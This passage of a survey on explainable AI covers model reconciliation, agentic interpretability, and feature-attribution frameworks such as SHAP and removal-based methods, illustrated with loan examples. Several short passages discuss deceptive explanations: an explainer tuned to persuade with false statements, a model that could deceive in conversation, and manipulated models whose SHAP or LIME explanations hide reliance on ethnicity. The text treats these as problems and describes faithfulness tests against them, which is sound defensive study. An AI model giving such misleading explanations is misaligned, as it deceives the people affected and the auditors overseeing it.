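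Readers may draw the same inference from an AI explanation. An applicant who sees a chart of her four largest SHAP values could conclude that nothing else counted, even if twenty smaller ones together outweighed them. An explainer built for a literal listener can't anticipate this. Harding and colleagues' speaker could, but they assume that this speaker is fully informed and wants only to help. A lender that uses a surrogate model to explain its refusals may lack full information and have other aims.

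### Explaining to someone with different beliefs

People often ask for an explanation because something surprised them, which suggests that their beliefs differ from the system's model. According to *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (2020), the explainer must then represent the person's beliefs, which may be false or incomplete, and predict how the person will revise them.

Research on planning has the most developed version, called model reconciliation. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a Fetch robot that has to carry a block to another place. The robot picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down. A person watching thinks tucking the arm is a wasted step. She doesn't know three facts about the robot: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking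 the arm also lowers the torso. Telling her the first fact is enough to make the robot's plan optimal by her own reckoning.

Chakraborti and colleagues call this a minimally complete explanation, meaning the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal in the person's updated model. In the teaching equation, P_L is 1 if the plan becomes optimal for her and 0 if it doesn't, and the prior favours short explanations. Listing every difference would also work, but the list could be very long.

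The shortest explanation can stop working when the person learns more, though. If they learn that moving requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking the arm lowers it, the plan will seem to lack a step. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a second kind of explanation, which must still hold after any further true correction. For the Fetch robot, adding that tucking the arm lowers the torso is enough. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that there can also be several shortest explanations, and that users value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory.

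The 2017 method assumes that the robot has the person's full model and that the person can plan as well as the robot. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) drops the first assumption for a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. When a user asks why the robot can't grasp the "greenish cup", a language model matches her words to the robot's lists of objects and actions, and infers the disagreement from the first mismatch. If the robot is wrong, she can correct it, for example by insisting that the microwave is open.

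In tests on 40 recorded situations, the system correctly explained every case of a missing object and 79% of the cases in which a condition for an action was unmet. Many failures came from odd names, such as the IKEA product name under which the robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet. Adding a dictionary of such names raised the 79% to 92%. These figures measure how often the system found the right disagreement. Besch and colleagues have not yet run a user study to test whether people understand the explanations.

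Engineers of self-explaining machines use a similar scheme, which Fey, Fränzle and Drechsler (2022) introduced in *Self-Explanation in Systems of Systems*. It has a model M of how a system behaves, a belief B about the current situation and a target T, the event to explain. An addressee A needs an explanation X if her own model and belief don't account for T. Dominik and Drechsler (2026), in *Behavior-Driven Explainability*, write the condition for success as

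M_A, B_A + X ⊨ T

which means that T follows from what she already had once she adds X. If X contradicts something she believed, it replaces that belief.

Dominik and Drechsler apply the pattern to a processor. A program fails when it tries to store a 32-bit word at address 34. The explanation is that such addresses must be divisible by four, and 34 is not. Their procedure finds this by searching the written specification for scenarios that end in the same error and picking those whose conditions overlap most with what happened. Although the framework includes the recipient's beliefs, B_A, the procedure doesn't use them, so an expert and a beginner who ask the same question get the same answer.

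The recipient's beliefs do affect the explanation in *Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems* (Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey, 2026). A wind park's control system sends a command to a turbine, which overrides it because of local conditions. The algorithm combines the turbine's model with the park's model of the turbine and finds assumptions about the turbine's situation, such as the wind speed, that make the two inconsistent. It removes these one at a time, starting with the most heavily weighted, until the models are consistent. The removed assumptions are the explanation. Engineers can write down the recipient's beliefs exactly because it is a machine, which nobody can do for a person.

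*Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating a person's beliefs from past conversations. For example, a household robot has put a birthday cake on the patio, and its owner asks why. "It needs to be kept cool" is true but doesn't help her, because she already knows it. She may not know that the cake is too big for the fridge, or that the patio is cold today. Or she may know both and think that a cake doesn't belong outside, in which case she should correct the robot. The paper suggests that the robot keep a record of what it and its owner probably both believe, and explain its action with the fact most likely to be new to her. If she had complained about the cold that morning, the robot would tell her that the cake doesn't fit in the fridge.

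### Explanation as dialogue

Yang and colleagues treat the recipient as passive, though they say an extended version could include users who ask questions. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. In agentic interpretability, a language model helps a user understand it over a long conversation. The model builds a picture of what the user knows and misunderstands, while the user builds a picture of the model. The model also takes the initiative, for example by offering a clarification the user didn't ask for.

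One of their hypothetical examples is a chess system that has discovered a strategy no human knows. The system detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, and sets her puzzles just beyond her current ability. In the four-part scheme, the explainee model changes after every reply, and the explainer chooses the next step of a lesson instead of one item from a fixed pool.

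This makes the method hard to test. Kim and colleagues write that the human is "entangled" in the loop, because her answers help determine the explanation. Two users will have different conversations, so researchers can't show both the same explanation and compare the results. Language models could play the user in early tests, but they still want to measure whether real people do better at a final task, such as finding a bug. A conversation also leaves nothing for others to inspect, so Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary at the end.

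They accept that conversation is a poor way to get a complete account of a model and may fail if the model is deceptive. For high-stakes safety work, they recommend methods that inspect the model's internals. The proposal is a position paper without experiments. Its main strength is a detailed picture of what each user finds convincing, which would be just as useful for misleading people.

### Persuasion and truth

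Yang and colleagues define an explanation's effectiveness as how far it shifts a person's belief towards the target. On this definition, no explanation can be effective for someone who already holds the target belief, which is reasonable. But a false explanation can also shift beliefs, and the teaching equation does not require Θ or x to be true.

Requiring a true target is necessary but not sufficient. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) describes a rescue worker who takes a roundabout route through a building after an earthquake. A teammate with an old map asks why he didn't use the door on the left. Rubble blocks the direct route in several places, and he would have to mention every pile to justify the detour. He could justify it in one sentence by saying that the door is blocked, but that isn't true. The teammate would still correctly conclude that the detour is the best route,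 but she would also avoid a usable door the next time she needed one.

Chakraborti and colleagues rule out such lies by allowing only corrections that agree with the robot's own model. A designer using Bayesian Teaching can do the same by admitting only true explanations to the pool Ω. This is easy when the explanations are real training images with their real labels, but much harder when they are generated text. Harding and colleagues' account also allows lies, because their speaker's formula has no separate term for truth, so she would prefer a false answer if it led Bob to a better choice.

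This matters more when the explainer is better at choosing. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines an AI "lie" as a false statement that has been strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. The definition doesn't require the system to believe anything, so it would cover false statements from a bank's explainer tuned to minimise complaints.

Testing whether people can predict the model's decisions doesn't reliably expose a false explanation either. Suppose a bank's model refuses loans based only on postcode, but the bank tells applicants that it refuses people who have been in their job for less than a year. If 90% of those people live in refused postcodes, and 90% of everyone else lives in accepted ones, anyone can predict 90% of decisions correctly by using the bank's explanation. The lie shows up only when someone changes an applicant's time in the job,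 keeps the postcode fixed, and finds that the decision never changes.

That is a test of faithfulness, and it needs access to the model but no human participants. Petsiuk and colleagues separated the two kinds of evidence when they evaluated RISE. It beat earlier methods on automatic metrics, which track the classifier's score as pixels are removed or restored in order of importance, but was only competitive on a metric that measures whether the map points to the object a person would pick out. For conversations, Kim and colleagues suggest altering a model's internals while it explains itself and checking its statements against what the alterations reveal. A deceptive model would then have to keep its statements consistent with evidence it doesn't control.

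## Splitting feature-based methods by their mathematical choices

Like tests of faithfulness, several frameworks for comparing explanation methods do not consider who receives the explanation. They mainly cover methods that score or select input features, and they break each method's calculation into separate mathematical choices. This makes them narrower than the four-part scheme but precise enough to support theorems.

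### Three choices behind 26 methods

One way to measure how much a feature matters is to remove it and see what changes. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing methods do some version of this. Each method specifies how to remove features, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the results.

Removing a feature is difficult because most models need a value for every feature. A bank's model can't score an application if the income is blank. The designer therefore has to choose a "subset function" F(x, S), which makes a prediction for input x using only the features in the set S. Two applicants who match on every feature in S must get the same prediction, whatever their other features are. When S contains all the features, F normally gives the same prediction as the original model f.

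The simplest way to remove features is to set them to zero or some other default. Another is to average the model's predictions over the values those features take in other people. A third is to train a separate model for each set of features. Some saliency methods blur part of an image, but this doesn't fully remove that part, because the blurred region still depends on the original pixels and a large object such as a mountain remains visible.

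The model behaviour is a function u(S) that gives one number for each set of features. It can be the prediction for one applicant, so that u(S) = F(x, S), or the negative of the model's average error over a whole dataset, so that higher is better. This choice separates SHAP from SAGE, a global method that also uses Shapley values. SHAP scores a feature by how far it moves one prediction, even if that makes the prediction less accurate, whereas SAGE scores a feature by how much it reduces the average error.

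A model with 20 features has more than a million possible sets, so nobody could read u directly. The last step is a function E that turns u into one score per feature or a short list of important features. The easiest score compares the full set of features, D, with the same set minus one feature: u(D) − u(D \ {i}). The Shapley value uses every set:

φ_i(u) = (1/d) Σ [u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|)

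Here d is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S that lacks feature i, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. Each set size therefore gets the same total weight.

| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zeros | One prediction | Effect of removing one feature |
| RISE | Zeros | One prediction | Average prediction when the feature is present |
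| SHAP | Average over other values | One prediction | Shapley value |
| SAGE | Average over other values | Error over a dataset | Shapley value |
| Permutation test | Average over other values | Error over a dataset | Effect of removing one feature |
| Meaningful Perturbations | Blurring | One prediction | Small region whose removal lowers the score |

Occlusion and RISE differ only in the summary, and SHAP and SAGE differ only in the behaviour. Any combination of the three choices is possible, so gaps in the table are potential new methods. Covert, Lundberg and Lee tested 80 combinations, 68 of them new, in *Explaining by Removing*, the longer version of their paper.

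The three choices don't fully determine an explanation. The methods L2X and REAL-X agree on all three but give different results, because they differ in how they train the models that make predictions from partial inputs. Covert and colleagues mention this in a footnote.

### One loan, two rankings

Suppose a bank's model considers only whether applicants have a steady income and whether they are free of debt. It scores applicants 0.1 if they have neither, 0.3 if they have only a steady income, 0.2 if they are only free of debt, and 0.9 if they have both. An applicant who has both asks how much each contributed to her score.

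One way to remove a feature is to treat it as absent. Her steady income then adds 0.2 if it comes first (from 0.1 to 0.3) and 0.7 if it comes after her freedom from debt (from 0.2 to 0.9). Its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. Freedom from debt adds 0.1 or 0.6, averaging 0.35, so income appears more important.

Now suppose the designer averages over the bank's applicants instead. Among them, 90% have a steady income and, independently, 10% are free of debt.

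| What the model knows about her | Score if missing features are absent | Score averaged over applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.335 |
| Steady income | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Free of debt | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Income now adds 0.025 if it comes first and 0.07 if it comes second, for a Shapley value of about 0.05. Freedom from debt adds 0.495 or 0.54, for a Shapley value of about 0.52. The ranking has reversed, even though the model, the applicant and the summary are the same.

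Both calculations are correct, but they make different comparisons. When the comparison is with absent features, the applicant's income matters a lot because someone without it would score at most 0.2. Compared with the bank's usual applicants, her income is unremarkable, but her lack of debt sets her apart.

This difference doesn't show up in the four-part scheme if its modelled recipient only adds SHAP scores to a base value, because she gets a total of 0.9 from both sets of scores. The removal framework shows which choice caused the reversal.

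### Is there a right way to remove a feature?

*Explaining by Removing* uses probability theory to argue for one removal method. Many models estimate the probability of an outcome given all of a person's features. A prediction from fewer features should then be the probability given only those features, and the laws of probability determine how to calculate it. In the loan example, the score for someone known only to have a steady income must be the average of 0.9 and 0.3, weighted by how likely such a person is to be free of debt. If 10% of people with a steady income are free of debt, the score is 0.36. Any other number would contradict either the model's predictions or the facts about the population.

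Conditional removal averages the model's output over the values that missing features are likely to take given the known ones. It is provably the only consistent extension of a model for a given population. Setting features to "absent" is also consistent, but for a population in which everyone is in debt and nobody has a steady income. Training a separate model for each set of features approximates conditional removal if every model is good enough.

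When features are correlated, however, conditional removal can give credit to features that the model never uses. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.8 to people with a steady income and 0.2 to everyone else. Half the population has a steady income, and the same half lives in the north of the city. The model ignores addresses, but knowing that an applicant lives in the north is enough to infer that her score is 0.8. Whichever of address and income is added first therefore raises her expected score from 0.5 to 0.8, and the other adds nothing, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.15.

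Marginal removal instead averages over everyone's values, whether or not they fit with what is known. It attributes 0.3 to income and nothing to address. An engineer who wants to know what the model calculates would prefer this answer. Someone checking for discrimination might prefer the conditional one, because it shows that the model's decisions follow the city's geography. *Explaining by Removing* acknowledges that other removal methods may be better for studying a model's mechanism, so the probability argument doesn't settle the choice.

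Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, used the split to prove how stable different explanations are. They analysed removal and summary separately and then combined the results. Let L be the fastest rate at which the model's output can change as its input changes. If the designer uses default values or marginal removal, predictions from partial inputs can't change faster than L either. With conditional removal, the limit is

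L + 2BM

where B is the largest size the output can have, and M limits how fast the likely values of the missing features change with the known ones. If the features are independent, M is zero and the disadvantage disappears. If they are strongly related, M can be large, and a small change in an applicant's data may change her explanation considerably.

The summary step can then at most double the largest change in the predictions. Shapley values and the scores from removing one feature at a time are both weighted averages of differences between two predictions, so if no prediction changes by more than 0.01, no score can change by more than 0.02. Shapley values are therefore no more stable than the simpler scores in the worst case.

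Conditional removal is more robust to changes in the model than default values or marginal removal. If two models agree on every realistic applicant but differ on combinations that never occur, such as a retired 19-year-old, conditional removal gives both the same scores because it considers only realistic combinations. Default values and marginal removal can produce impossible applicants, and a bank could exploit this by changing how its model treats them. The explanations might then hide the model's reliance on ethnicity, for example, although no real decision had changed. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that deceived LIME and SHAP in this way.

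An auditor who suspects such manipulation therefore has reason to use conditional removal, even if it is somewhat less stable. But the guarantees assume that she can calculate it exactly. In practice she has to estimate the relationships between features from data, which is harder and more error-prone than using the alternatives.

### How much of an interaction belongs to each feature

In the loan example, having a steady income and having no debt count for far more together than separately. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) classifies methods by how they divide up such interactions. Functional ANOVA is a statistical technique for writing a model's output as the sum of a baseline, an effect for each feature, an additional effect for each pair of features, and so on.

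If missing features count as absent, the applicant's score of 0.9 is the sum of a 0.1 baseline, 0.2 for income, 0.1 for having no debt, and 0.5 for the interaction between the two features. A feature's "pure" effect excludes the interaction, its "full" effect includes all of it, and its "partial" effect includes an equal share of it. The partial effect is the Shapley value, so income gets 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45.

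| Effect | Income, others absent | No debt, others absent | Income, averaged | No debt, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Partial (Shapley) | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Full | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.54 |

When the designer treats missing features as absent, the full effects add up to 1.3, although the applicant's score is only 0.8 above the baseline, because both effects include the whole interaction of 0.5. When the designer averages over applicants instead, the interaction shrinks to 0.045. Most applicants already have the steady income that makes having no debt valuable, so most of the interaction becomes part of the effect of having no debt. The amount of interaction in a model therefore also depends on how the designer removes features.

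Here, changing the type of effect never changes the ranking, but in other cases it can change a score's sign. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a sentiment-analysis language model the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The pure effect of "but" was negative. Its partial and full effects were positive, because "but" weakens the effect of "bad" and strengthens that of "enjoyable". In a model of California house prices, residents' median income had almost no pure effect but a strong full effect, mainly through its interactions with location.

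Users of the framework choose a method by answering four questions. Should it explain one prediction or the model's general behaviour? Should it report on single features, groups or interactions? How far should it reflect the relationships between features in the data? How much of the interactions should it include? These questions are more useful than a label such as "local, post hoc and model-agnostic", since each answer changes the calculation. But a loan applicant would need a lot of help to answer the last two, and the framework doesn't show how to derive the answers from what she wants to do. It also leaves out counterfactuals.

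### Explanations as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, start from imitation rather than removal. They treat an explanation as a simple model g that copies a complex model f near an input x₀:

g* = argmin E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)], with g chosen from G and ξ drawn from Z

G is the class of simple models allowed, such as linear ones. Z is the neighbourhood, meaning the distribution of random changes ξ that the designer makes to the input. The loss ℓ measures how poorly g approximates f after each change, and E averages the loss over the changes. The designer also chooses whether to add each change to the input or multiply the input by it.

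Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju prove that eight popular methods fit this formula, all with linear models.

| Method | Changes to the input | What the linear model imitates |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Adds random noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Adds random noise | Gradients |
| Vanilla gradients | Adds noise close to zero | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | Multiplies the input by a number between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
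| Gradient × Input | Multiplies the input by a number just below 1 | Gradients |
| LIME | Switches features off, favouring copies close to the original | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Switches features off, using Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Switches off one feature at a time | Changes in output |

SmoothGrad is an example of how the proofs work. It averages a model's gradients over many noisy copies of an image, apparently just to get a cleaner picture. The same average results from fitting a linear model whose gradient matches the complex model's as closely as possible across the noisy copies. A linear model's gradient is its weights, which are the same everywhere, and the weights with the smallest average squared distance from the complex model's gradients are the mean of those gradients. As the noise shrinks to zero, the copies converge to the original image and the explanation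 becomes the ordinary gradient there.

The framework excludes some well-known methods, including Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT. Some of these produce maps that barely depend on the model they are meant to explain. Others can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function, so they can't be approximating that function.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

An explanation that imitates a model well in one neighbourhood may fail in another. Han and colleagues turn this into a theorem by measuring how far the model is from the whole class of simple models:

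d(f, G) = min over g of max over x of ℓ(f, g, x)

This is the largest error of the best possible simple model. By the theorem, any explanation g*, however accurate in its own neighbourhood, has a largest error of at least d(f, G) in some other neighbourhood of x₀.

The proof starts from the input where g* makes its largest error overall. That error is at least d(f, G), the lowest worst-case error that any simple model achieves. The new neighbourhood is the straight line from x₀ to that input. Since the line contains the input, the largest error on it is also at least d(f, G).

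For example, suppose f(x) = x², the inputs range from 0 to 2, and the simple models are straight lines. At x₀ = 1, the tangent 2x − 1 is accurate to within 0.01 for inputs between 0.9 and 1.1. At x = 2, the function equals 4 but the tangent gives 3, an error of 1. The best line for the whole range is 2x − 0.5, whose error is never more than 0.5. So d(f, G) is 0.5, and the tangent's error exceeds this on part of the segment from 1 to 2.

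The theorem shows that "the most accurate explanation" of a complicated model has no meaning until someone specifies where the explanation has to be accurate. A person deciding whether to ask for a £500 raise, for example, needs a different neighbourhood from someone considering a change of career. The theorem is still weaker than its name suggests. It doesn't show that all methods are equally good on average, or that accuracy in one neighbourhood has to come at the expense of another. The second neighbourhood may consist mostly of inputs that nobody will ever encounter. If the complex model is itself linear, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem places no constraint on explanations.

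### Advice on choosing a method

Han and colleagues suggest choosing methods by a test they call model recovery. If the model being explained belongs to G, the class of interpretable models, the method should be able to return that model exactly. Suppose a bank's score is 0.02 times an applicant's income in thousands of pounds. For an applicant earning £30,000, SmoothGrad returns 0.02, the model's weight. Integrated Gradients returns 0.6, the weight multiplied by the applicant's income, so it fails the test.

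For continuous data such as income, they therefore recommend SmoothGrad, vanilla gradients and C-LIME. For yes-or-no data, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion, because gradients don't apply to such data. They find none of the eight methods suitable for discrete data with more than two values, such as the number of children in a household, and advise designing a new one.

The recovery test seems too strict as a general guide. Another £1,000 of income would add 0.02 to the applicant's score, and her whole income contributes 0.6 compared with having none. Both figures are correct, and dividing 0.6 by her income in thousands of pounds gives 0.02. Han and colleagues themselves note that a small change to the loss function would let Integrated Gradients pass.

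They have a better argument against methods that only switch features on and off. Suppose a score rises and falls like a wave as a feature increases, and is zero both at the applicant's value and when the feature is zero. Switching the feature off wouldn't change the score, so Occlusion would assign it no effect, even though a small increase in the feature could change the score a lot.

Han and colleagues' advice also conflicts with that of *Explaining by Removing*, which describes the Shapley value as the most complete summary of how a model works. *Explaining by Removing* favours Shapley values because they divide the whole prediction among the features and account for interactions. Han and colleagues advise against KernelSHAP for continuous data because it doesn't return a linear model's weights. Both describe the method correctly and agree on the mathematics. They disagree because each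 framework needs an outside standard of quality, and neither bases that standard on what a user has to do.

### Tests that favour a method's own choices

Petsiuk and colleagues evaluated RISE with automatic tests that remove or restore pixels in order of importance. Any such test needs a way to remove features, as does the explanation method it evaluates.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee demonstrated the problem on images of handwritten digits. They compared two explanations that used Shapley values. One replaced missing pixels with zeros, while the other approximated conditional removal using a surrogate trained to reproduce the original model's predictions from partial images. They then removed pixels in order of importance and measured how much the model's error rose, with a larger increase indicating a better explanation.

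| How the test removes pixels | Explanation using zeros | Explanation using the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Sets them to zero | 10.29 | 4.44 |
| Uses the surrogate | 0.47 | 3.15 |
| Uses a new model trained with missing pixels | 0.69 | 3.73 |

Each explanation scores better when the test removes pixels the same way the explanation does. The last row is not a fully neutral comparison, although neither explanation used its new model. *Explaining by Removing* points out that this model also approximates conditional removal, and that it measures how much information the pixels contain rather than how the original model uses them.

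Han and colleagues found the same pattern with data on life expectancy and home loans. When they replaced unimportant features with zeros, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and vanilla gradients did best. A method's place in a published ranking may therefore depend mostly on how closely it resembles the test. This could also explain part of RISE's lead over earlier methods.

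The four-part scheme alone would not have revealed this. It might prompt a researcher to ask whether the explainee model matches real people, but a test based on removing pixels doesn't involve people.

### Training data and internal components

Explanation methods can score training data and the internal components of networks as well as features. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have developed similar methods for each of these separately, and they identify three techniques that the methods share.

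| Technique | Features | Training data | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Occlusion, SHAP | Leave-one-out, Data Shapley | Causal tracing, Neuron Shapley |
| Gradients | SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | Influence functions, TracIn | Attribution patching |
| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

For training data, perturbation means removing a past case and training the model again. Leave-one-out does this for every case, so a bank with 10,000 past cases would need 10,000 extra rounds of training. Influence functions use gradients to estimate the same effect without retraining. Datamodels trains the model on many subsets of the data, then fits a linear model to predict the output based on which cases each subset included, and uses the linear model's weights as the cases' scores.

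Causal tracing does something similar inside a network. The researcher runs the network on a normal input, then on a corrupted one, and then on the corrupted one again with one component's activity restored to its value from the normal run. The component's score is how much this restores the original output. Attribution patching estimates this score by multiplying the change in the component's activity by a gradient, so the researcher doesn't have to run the network separately for each component.

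The comparison also reveals gaps. For example, researchers have used second-order gradients, which measure how gradients change, for features and training data but apparently not components. Zhang and colleagues suggest filling such gaps. They also expect solutions to common problems, such as heavy computation and results that vary between runs, to transfer from one area to another.

This unification is looser than the others. Removing a feature changes a trained model's input, while removing a training case produces a different model, so a theorem about one may not apply to the other even though both are perturbations. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that LIME and Datamodels count as perturbation methods too, and this overlap between techniques makes their table closer to a taxonomy than a decomposition in that respect.

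They hypothesize that Han and colleagues' framework could extend to all three areas. For training data, they propose that methods approximate the model's weights as a function of its training examples. Datamodels, one of their own examples, approximates the model's output instead, so the hypothesis would need rewording to cover it.

The practical argument for combining the approaches is stronger. Feature scores might show no reliance on an applicant's ethnicity, while analyzing the model's components reveals neurons that represent it and analyzing the training data reveals the biased past decisions that produced those neurons.

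### What the mathematics leaves out about users

None of these frameworks models how people read an explanation. Han and colleagues state that they study faithfulness. Their formula accounts for human understanding only through G, the class of "interpretable" models, and they leave it to user studies to determine which models belong in G.

*Explaining by Removing* also looks to psychology for support. When people imagine how an accident could have been avoided, they tend to replace something surprising with something more normal. Conditional removal similarly gives more weight to likely alternatives. In the loan example, it gives most of the credit to the applicant's unusual lack of debt. This also fits Harding and colleagues' account, in which a speaker cites the unusual cause when an outcome needs several causes together.

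But these findings concern the explanations people come up with themselves, which may differ from how they interpret a number on a chart. *Explaining by Removing* also cites a user study in which people were less likely to understand SHAP charts than simpler explanations. The paper concludes that an incomplete explanation may be more useful if people can understand it, but its framework can't calculate when that is true.

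If the bank averages over its other applicants, the chart for the applicant who scored 0.9 gives her steady income only 0.05. She could easily take this to mean that her job hardly matters and leave it before the loan is final, which would lower her score to 0.2. The 0.05 is correct, but it compares her with other applicants, nearly all of whom also have steady incomes. To find out whether applicants understand that comparison, the bank would have to show them the chart and ask what they think would happen if they lost their jobs.

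## Recording the route from question to explanation

The applicant would be less likely to misread the 0.05 if the bank told her that the number compares her with its other applicants. The General Framework for Generating Explanations (GFGE), which Zhong published in October 2026, requires a record of such assumptions for every claim in an explanation. It covers the whole process, from someone's question to the chart or letter they receive, and includes methods that don't score features.

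Zhong borrows a distinction from research on knowledge management between "sense-reading", which means interpreting information, and "sense-giving", which means conveying its meaning to someone else. An analyst at the bank interprets evidence about the model and then explains it to the applicant. The applicant has to interpret that explanation in turn, and may not understand it the way the analyst intended.

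### Inputs, roles and records

A GFGE description starts with a question, an audience and a context. The question has a type (such as "why?", "what if?" or "how could I?") and concerns a particular output. It may also include an alternative to compare that output with and constraints the person sets. The context contains background assumptions and the changes that are possible. For example, a loan applicant might ask how she could have got the loan with a raise of no more than £15,000, and the context would include the fact that her age can't go down.

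GFGE then gives each operation one of five roles.

| Role | What it covers | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Data interpretation | What features mean and which of them can change | "Time in job" counts months with the current employer |
| Model interpretation | Reading a mechanism that the model itself uses | A branch of the bank's own decision tree |
| Output interpretation | Recording the model's outputs for real or altered inputs | Refusal at £30,000, approval at £45,000 |
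| Post hoc analysis | Extra work such as fitting a surrogate or searching for counterfactuals | Computing SHAP values |
| Aggregation | Selecting, ordering and wording claims for the audience | The letter to the applicant |

A claim's role depends on where it comes from, not on its form. The rule "Refuse if income is below £35,000" comes from model interpretation if the bank's model applies it, but from post hoc analysis if it is taken from a surrogate tree.

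Aggregation can't add claims. If a language model turns SHAP values into a paragraph that calls the applicant's income "unstable", the bank needs separate evidence for that claim before sending it. A role can be inactive if the question doesn't require it, but if the question does and the method provides nothing, Zhong marks the gap as unresolved.

Each claim has a record with seven fields. For a counterfactual, it might look like this:

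| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model would have approved the application at an income of £45,000 |
| Source | The model's output for the altered application |
| Operation | A query to the model |
| Earlier claims used | The candidate found by the search, and the list of features that can change |
| Scope | This application only |
| Assumptions | Income can rise while everything else stays the same |
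| Limitations | No evidence that she could get such a raise |

### A counterfactual search

Zhong represents a method as a graph, with an arrow wherever one operation uses a claim produced by another. The operations can come in any order, and a role can occur more than once.

EECE (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) finds counterfactuals for random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. It performs model interpretation when it reads the regions into which the trees divide the possible inputs, post hoc analysis when it searches those regions for a counterfactual, and output interpretation when it checks the forest's decision for each candidate.

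Suppose a bank uses a forest of three decision trees and follows the majority vote. The first tree approves anyone who earns at least £40,000. The second approves anyone who earns at least £45,000 or has been in their job for at least two years. The third approves only people who have been in their job for at least two years. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has been in her job for eight months gets no votes for approval.

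| Candidate | Votes for approval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Income of £40,000 | 1 | Refused |
| Income of £45,000 | 2 | Approved |
| Two years in the job | 2 | Approved |

The £40,000 candidate changes one tree's vote, and only the check on the whole forest shows that this isn't enough to change the decision. The two-year candidate passes the check, but the applicant would need another 16 months to reach it, a fact that has to come from data interpretation. Without that fact, the bank can correctly tell the applicant what would have changed the decision but not what to do now, even if it has recorded every step of the search.

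### Hybrid methods repeat and reorder the roles

Zhong and Negre's (2022) method for recommender systems computes Shapley values and then searches for a counterfactual, trying the most influential features first. Both steps are post hoc analysis, so the route includes that role twice in a row. The next step is output interpretation, which checks what the system would recommend for each candidate counterfactual.

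The arrows between operations are useful here because the search depends on how the analyst calculated the Shapley values. For the applicant who scored 0.9, the ranking of income and freedom from debt depended on the comparison, so a search for changes that would lower her score could start with either feature. Any counterfactual it found would be true, since a query had confirmed it, but she might see a different one depending on which feature the search started with. An auditor could trace this back through the records to the choice of comparison.

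CBM-zero, by Wang, Popel and Sulam (2025), puts post hoc analysis before model interpretation, reversing the more usual order. It uses a reversible mapping to convert a trained network into a predictor that works through human concepts. Zhong counts building the mapping as post hoc analysis because the original network didn't use it. Reading how the concepts lead to outputs in the converted predictor is then model interpretation.

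Researchers therefore have to record which predictor a claim describes. Even if both predictors give the same outputs, the original network may not have used those concepts. Sutter and colleagues' result about reversible transformations shows how easily a flexible enough mapping can make a network appear to follow a chosen algorithm.

### The boundary cases and two earlier frameworks

Zhong tests the boundaries between roles with three methods by other researchers. The first is CBM-zero, and the second is ReCalX, from *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025). Methods such as LIME rely on a model's outputs for altered inputs. The model's probabilities for these inputs may be badly calibrated, meaning that they don't match how often the predicted outcome occurs. For example, a model might give a 95% chance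 of default to applications with two blank fields when only 60% of those applicants default. Scores based on that output could be misleading.

ReCalX adjusts the model's confidence according to how much of the input is missing. In Decker and colleagues' experiments, this substantially reduced calibration error and consistently improved the measured robustness and fidelity of explanations. ReCalX needs extra validation data but adds only milliseconds to each explanation. In GFGE, output interpretation records the scores, and post hoc analysis checks and adjusts them before computing the explanation. The bank should also record whether its deployed model uses the adjusted scores. If the deployed model doesn't use them, the explanation describes a slightly different model.

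The third method, FaithLM, tests a language model's stated reasons by intervening on them and revises those that fail. Zhong treats the stated reasons as outputs and the tests as post hoc analysis. FaithLM bases its revisions on these tests rather than on feedback from readers, so whether anyone understands the final text remains unresolved.

Zhong then describes the three methods using Schwalbe and Finzel's taxonomy and *A Roadmap of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Huang and Yao, 2024). The roadmap lists the people involved with an AI system, what they need at each stage of its development and use, and the questions they ask, then connects those questions to methods.

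| Method | Taxonomy | Roadmap | What GFGE adds | What remains unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM-zero | Based on concepts, needs access to the model | An audience and a stage of development | The analyst builds the mapping before reading the mechanism | What the concepts mean, and how to present them |
| ReCalX | Post hoc, based on altered inputs | A need to debug predictions | The scores depend on calibration | Who will receive the explanation |
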